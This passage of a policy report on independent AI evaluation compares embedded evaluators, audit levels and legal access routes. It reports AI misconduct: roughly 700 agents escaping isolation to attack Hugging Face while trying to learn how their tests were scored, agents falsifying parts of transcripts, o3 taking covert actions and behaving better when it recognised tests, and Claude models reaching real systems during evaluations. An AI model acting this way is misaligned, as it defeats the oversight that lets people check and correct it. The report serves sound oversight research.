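These are useful research projects, but the evaluators can't talk to staff or read internal messages as an employee could. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who knows something embarrassing to OpenAI might reasonably keep quiet. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff can treat METR's team much like colleagues.

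The projects are also narrower than the job Amodei described. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's plan.

Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The three have a dispute with their former employer, but they also know how it dealt with evaluators. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make remaining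 staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. The company says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but those commitments fall short of what Altman promised in September.

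By early December, OpenAI had one completed pilot and four limited agreements. If Apollo started work when it signed, its four months will end in mid-March 2027.

### Six people in a company of thousands

Even excellent access is of limited use to a team without time to use it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Employee-level access gives METR's team as many documents, incident reports and test results as an employee would have, and the team must read these while designing its own evaluations. In Krell's experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they reach but leave much of the rest unexamined. METR's team can't easily share the work with METR's other staff, because Anthropic's terms keep the two groups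 separate.

A small team reading transcripts could learn a good deal about common problems and still miss the single worst incident. Anthropic's own search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Six people reading 200 transcripts a day for 250 days would get through 300,000, or about 0.06 per cent. If one transcript in 100,000 showed misbehaviour, a random sample of that size would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such transcript. If the whole collection contained only one bad transcript, the chance of finding it would be about 0.06 per cent.

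Embedded evaluators can follow up alerts or ask an engineer which incidents were most worrying, rather than sampling at random. The two researchers at OpenAI found a serious weakness in only three weeks because they concentrated on one monitoring system. Their result is good evidence that small teams can find important flaws, but not that the systems they had no time to examine were sound.

AI agents can also help a small team of evaluators read more material, but people still have to check the important results. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and relied heavily on agents for their analysis. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

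The best reply to Krell is that the arrangement is new and six people are enough for a pilot. METR can learn which records are useful, whether employees speak candidly and how redactions work in practice before anyone commits to a larger team. Krell accepts that this is a pilot and advises people to treat the findings as results from a pilot. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

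## The case for access required by law

Anthropic gave METR's six researchers access voluntarily and can end it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the risk of losing access can pressure evaluators to soften their findings. People who hold the third position want evaluators to have a legal right of access, like that of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. Evaluators could then see as much as embedded ones do now, with less risk of losing access if they publish a damaging report.

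How much a legal right of access would help depends on who chooses the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator expects to assess a company five more times, and a harsh report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing all five assessments. The expected loss from a harsh report is then 1.5 assessments. If a law required the company to have an evaluator but let the company choose which one, the expected loss would be the same, because the company could still replace a harsh evaluator with a gentler one. The loss would disappear only if someone other than the company chose the evaluator.

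### What auditors would verify

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, and some of his many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might do the audits.

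The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading about its developer. An auditor might find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but never see a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Or it might defend its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

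Auditors would examine governance and computing hardware as well as models. Hardware matters because even a secret training run uses computing power. If a company can't account for a large share of its chips' time, it may be hiding something or may not know what its own staff are doing.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. They give rough costs and say when each level might become feasible, assuming enough investment.

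| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, its chains of thought and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000; feasible already |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, incident and decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
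| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

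The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits of this kind. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A level 4 auditor doesn't assume this. That level is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

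The proposal sets level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably comes closest to level 2, since level 3 would require fuller access and many more people.

### Independence and the auditors' own overseer

Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. A stricter rule might leave too few auditors, because many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies. People moving between a company and its auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. If long waits proved impractical, people who had recently left the company could do narrow technical jobs on an audit that someone else leads.

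Auditors would also avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but there are few frontier AI companies to audit. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord would get at least 17 per cent of its fees from one of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

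No auditor's pay could depend on its findings, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. This partly addresses the problem that a company with something to hide can cite security, because its refusal would count against it unless it could justify the secrecy to an arbitrator.

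A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, accredit auditors and punish bad ones by fining them or withdrawing their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The body could check an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

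*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments begin with their own purchases and require audits of AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. It does not call outright for a law requiring every frontier company to submit to audits. Such a law would reach more companies, but existing law contains few substantive safety standards for auditors to apply.

### Securing access and separating payment

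Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure access much sooner. He proposes that it send third-party evaluators into companies to investigate incidents and permanently monitor safety practices. The permanent evaluators would read the company's Slack messages, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. They would also have a direct line to government. Like METR, Leicht thinks testing a model shortly before its release can come too late.

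Leicht would prefer a law but did not expect Congress to pass one in time. As a stopgap, he suggests that the White House tell the companies what it wants. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings by suing, and Meta and xAI would not risk their relations with the administration. He calls this government by phone call and admits it is objectionable and "not precisely constitutional".

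Leicht's plan would give companies less power over evaluators, and he argues that evaluators could become more adversarial once their access no longer depended on the companies. But he doesn't think a mandate would remove every source of capture, and he calls the remaining risk an open problem. People who work together every day can still grow too sympathetic to each other. Rotating evaluators and having more of them to choose from would help, and government would have to keep some expertise of its own to supervise them.

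Leicht leaves the question of payment largely open. Under the plan Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, frontier companies would each pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even the smallest contribution would pay for several level 2 audits.

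An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility rules for assessors and rotate the assessors after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The plan would remove assessors' commercial reason to please a particular company, but companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund, and a company that contributed could still refuse assessors access. The plan would work better alongside a legal right of access.

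### The legal routes in December 2026

Of the routes below, only the European and Californian ones have any basis in law yet.

| Route | Who gains access | Who chooses and pays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | The company hires its own | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | Probably the company | Bill in Congress |
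| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Unclear | Bill in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government | Discussion draft |
| California | Private verification organisations | Probably the company | Adopted in 2026, on top of a 2025 transparency law |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external evaluators | The company finds its own | In use, but companies need not sign |

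The accord has the nearest deadline. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor reports to that committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but a company would not break any law by hiring a lenient auditor or none at all.

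*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers' practices.

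Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the longer draft it came from would have required audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance. The original bill would have overridden state rules on audits. Trahan's November revision would preserve state laws that are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

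The SAFE AI Act would do most to separate evaluators from companies, because the evaluators would work for the government. They would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release, which would cover the period that METR and Leicht worry about most. The act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and although Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by themselves.

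Anthropic wants legislation too. In October it was circulating a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals and prevent Anthropic from withdrawing the access it has granted.

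California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier companies to publish safety information and report incidents, but it doesn't give outside auditors a right of access. Leicht reported in 2026 that the state had just adopted the independent-verification approach too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports this approach in the FRONTIER Act, describes it as a competitive market of verifiers in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Companies in such a market would normally choose and pay their own verifier, so they could replace a harsh one.

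Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluation, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is reasonable while so few qualified evaluators exist, but it gives companies little reason to search hard. Article 92 of the Act is closer to a right of access, because it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code.

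### Objections and replies

Governments may lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and Leicht thinks the US government lacks it. Like Brundage and colleagues, he would have private evaluators do the work under public oversight. But Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency did not finish in time, the company could release the model anyway.

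Government evaluators could still be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since they would have only about five frontier companies to cover, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Private evaluators are also scarce, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field, including government institutes, probably has a few hundred full-time staff. A shortage of people is therefore a problem for any mandate, whoever employs the evaluators.

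Political control is a more serious worry, because a government could use evaluators' findings to punish a company it disliked. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, raised the opposite concern, arguing that a federal review shaped by the technology giants would be no better than leaving decisions to a few executives.

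Leicht replies that private evaluators put some distance between officials and the companies. But his phone calls would leave the decision to act with the White House. Anthropic's draft guards better against arbitrary action, because only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. But under the draft the government could act only on a narrow set of extreme risks, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers it weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

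Companies also fear leaks, and a legal right of access could bring in more people than they would have invited. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. AI auditors could work on company premises and devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. They could also face professional or legal penalties for leaking. OpenAI used some of these precautions in its summer pilot. Software that lets an evaluator run tests without seeing a company's secrets is less mature than these precautions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small, non-production systems.

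Finally, a law might lock in standards before anyone knows what good ones look like. Standards often take years to revise, while models change within months. Companies required to meet a particular measure may also work to satisfy it rather than to make the model safe. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping general goals fixed and letting auditors revise their methods, but if the rules are too loose, companies can choose the auditor who interprets them most leniently.

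Delay is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Leicht's proposal suggests a way to avoid this delay by requiring access first and settling the standards later. An investigator doesn't need a finished safety standard to find out how an agent escaped or whether a company followed its own rules.

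### Four questions that divide the positions

The disagreement between staying outside, working inside and obtaining access by law comes down to four questions.

Outside evaluators rely on there being many of them to detect problems, while embedded evaluators rely on access to records and staff. But even an embedded evaluator may see only what the company has agreed to show.

A law could let embedded evaluators publish more by limiting the redactions they now have to accept, but it could also require the full report to go to a regulator and leave the public with a summary.

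Closeness to a company may bias an evaluator's judgement. If the main cause is the company's power to end the relationship, a legal right of access and independent funding should remove much of the bias. If the main cause is friendship, shared assumptions or the hope of a job, evaluators with a legal right of access could be as biased as those the company invites.

Whether findings change what a company does depends partly on the evaluator's leverage, the ability to change the company's behaviour by penalising it or offering it benefits. Outside evaluators rely on publicity, while embedded evaluators rely on the company's willingness to listen and perhaps on its fear of what they will publish. A regulator that can fine a company or block a release has far more leverage than an evaluator who can only publish a report.

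## What evaluators can detect at each level of access

An evaluator can miss a real danger (a false negative) or report one that doesn't exist (a false positive). Suppose a model refuses to answer questions about growing a pathogen. An evaluator with only a customer's access can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. If the evaluator wrongly assumes the model lacks the knowledge, the company may release a dangerous model.

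Evaluators with too little information can also overestimate a model's capabilities. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams with code. This looked impressive, but people had posted TikZ drawings of many animals online, and GPT-4 may have learned from similar ones. An evaluator who could search the training data could check whether it included such drawings.

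### Three levels of access

"Access" can refer to how deeply evaluators can examine a model, what the company tells them about it, or how long they have to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately, then combines them into three access levels. Its aim is to clarify the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it.

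| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and raw chains of thought | The model's standing instructions, risky topics in its training data, how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible outputs | Adds details of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
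| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and the ability to change them | Adds complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 would help with the pathogen question, because evaluators could ask a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But they would probably find only the more obvious dangers.

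At AL2, evaluators can use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. They can also measure rare behaviour more efficiently. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a harmful request. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer. If the company shows the probability of each possible next word, the evaluator can see the probability of "yes" after asking once.

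AL3 allows evaluators to look inside the model for problems such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions might never find the trigger. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how evaluators can look for backdoors using gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI is a later exception.

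SecureBio had four days with Astra, which fell far short of even AL1, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra documents would not have helped these evaluators much, since they would hardly have had time to read them. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for companies.

### When deeper access helps

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can fully replace another. Goyal, Cen and Ho ran experiments on a similar question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) and found that the answer depends on what the auditor is looking for.

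Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see. One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 simple models the researchers had built. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access.

The probes were much better at catching a dishonest developer when they had access to the model's internal layers. In this task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted.

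The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one internal layer gave the probes most of the benefit, and access to more layers added little. More access did not always improve the probes' results on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data.

A company could therefore reasonably offer an auditor who is checking for bias more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but more queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor needed to know whether the company was cheating. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models, since two of the three tasks used very simple models. A better auditing method might also get more out of the same access. The experiments covered only access to models, so they don't measure how much an auditor would gain from logs or conversations with staff.

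### Models that recognise a test

More queries may also help little if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that this "evaluation awareness" increasingly weakens tests of behaviour. A model that can deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless to evaluators but act differently in real use.

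The best evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought while it worked. Removing its reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that recognising a test caused some of the good behaviour. If o3 acts in real use as it did with the reasoning about tests removed, the ordinary test understated the rate of covert actions by almost half.

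Evaluators with access to raw chains of thought can see when a model writes that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. In its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent and written awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. An evaluator with only black-box access could not have done any of these experiments.

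Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to activations, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions of models with weaker safeguards. If a company can make its own model less aware of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Apollo would be among the first to benefit, because it tests models for the frontier companies before release. But several of its figures come from Anthropic, which had little to gain by exaggerating how often its own models recognised tests.

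Evaluation awareness mainly weakens black-box results that show no misbehaviour. When a test does find misbehaviour, the result is still good evidence of it, even if the true rate is higher. In the o3 experiment, for example, the model acted covertly 13.2 per cent of the time before anyone edited its reasoning. Apollo therefore goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result.

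White-box methods can also mislead, since an evaluator has to interpret what a pattern of activations means. But they have done well in at least one direct comparison. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only black-box access did not.

### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

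An evaluator who knows a model well may still not know whether its developer has good reasons for calling it safe. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examined that argument using non-public material, including an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey.

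The survey was Anthropic's main evidence, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Sixteen employees answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

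METR also thought the wording might have nudged employees towards low answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Anthropic had already disclosed that five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer and that it asked them about it afterwards. It had also said that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and METR expected the company to correct the report.

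METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

Outsiders could not have discovered the missing answer or examined the survey's wording. But the evidence that persuaded METR came largely from tests of a released model and from public experience with it, and outsiders can use both. That evidence doesn't exist for a model that a company has just trained or uses only internally. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR needed scores from unreleased models.

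### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows what evaluators can learn about an incident when they have good records but little time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July 2026 and had them back twice in August, for six days in all. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

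The investigators read roughly 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They analysed the material using about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

These records contained much that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own systems. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the tests they were taking. Many knew that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their assigned task.

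The return visits greatly improved the inquiry. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. The team then discovered that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name.

With more data, the investigators could also check for gaps in the transcripts. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the investigators still had to trust the company, but the check would have exposed many careless omissions.

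OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they concealed it. They did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for fixing the problem, and its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), whose claims the investigators did not check.

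METR had recently described what a full investigation requires, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model changed. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and the interviews. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could therefore reconstruct what the agents did, but could not find out whether those agents would do it again.

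Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. They used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

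A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that this method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. That seems right, although three people could not have read the transcripts themselves in six days. Investigators could reduce the risk by using another company's model, or by having more people and time.

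OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting in California because the state's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

### What access costs

Companies already worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Deeper access to a model adds to that risk, because even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of its size and architecture. If an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard and is careless with the notes, an attacker who obtains them could use the same method.

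Evaluators have already become targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, someone stole a METR credential for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own use is often very heavy and it wasn't paying for the credits.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results, some of them from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR saw no evidence that the attackers had found it too, but considered both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A company could fairly ask for such precautions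 before it shares more with an evaluator.

Testing can cause harm too. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models were deliberately running without cybersecurity safeguards and reached the internet because of a mistake in the setup of a third-party test environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Since even AL1 includes models without safeguards, evaluators need secure places to run them.

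Like Brundage and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with precautions that other industries already use. A company can let evaluators run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on its own servers. It can also give them temporary accounts, record which files they open and provide a supervised reading room for the most sensitive documents.

These arrangements and evaluators' questions take up employees' time. Nine researchers helped the Hugging Face inquiry while OpenAI was still investigating the incident. A company can appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation, and standard terms would save both sides from renegotiating everything each time.

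### Keeping the evaluator's tests private

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. Like Gray Swan, an evaluator may want to keep its questions out of developers' training data, so that the next model can't do well by remembering the answers. Some tests contain hazardous information about weapons or cyberattacks.

Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting conflict using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If those overlap as well, the problem is mutual. For example, a company may need to confirm that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, but it would see their tests if it watched them work.

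A company that knows a test in detail can make its product behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and their emission controls worked properly during the test but less well on the road. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when evaluators are testing its model and often runs the model for them.

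Developers can promise not to keep records of an evaluator's queries, but the evaluator usually has no way to check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the company can also make an evaluation worse. After METR's early work on one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that companies could provide much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would keep more of their independence.

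Secure infrastructure could protect the secrets of both AI companies and evaluators. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers broadly agree that it can make deeper access possible, but companies have adopted much less of it than they could. Anthropic's small trial with the UK institute had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) went much further, testing a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private safety questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute.

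They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The evaluation works as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave. Its chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside.
2. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
3. If it matches, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
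4. The test runs inside, the evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

Each side can also hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that can't send information out of the enclave.

The evaluator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the signature. Trask and colleagues argue that the protection should hold unless the manufacturer colludes with the company that runs the computers. In their pilot, Google owned the model and ran the computers, so the evaluators had to trust the manufacturers not to help Google. A future test could use another company's cloud. Evaluators would also need a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers get.

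Enclaves are most useful for tests that an evaluator can write in advance and run automatically. They would not have helped METR find the missing survey answer, which it found only because it could ask Anthropic questions.

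## What evaluators may publish: METR's assessment of Anthropic and its redactions

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

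### Eleven weeks of access

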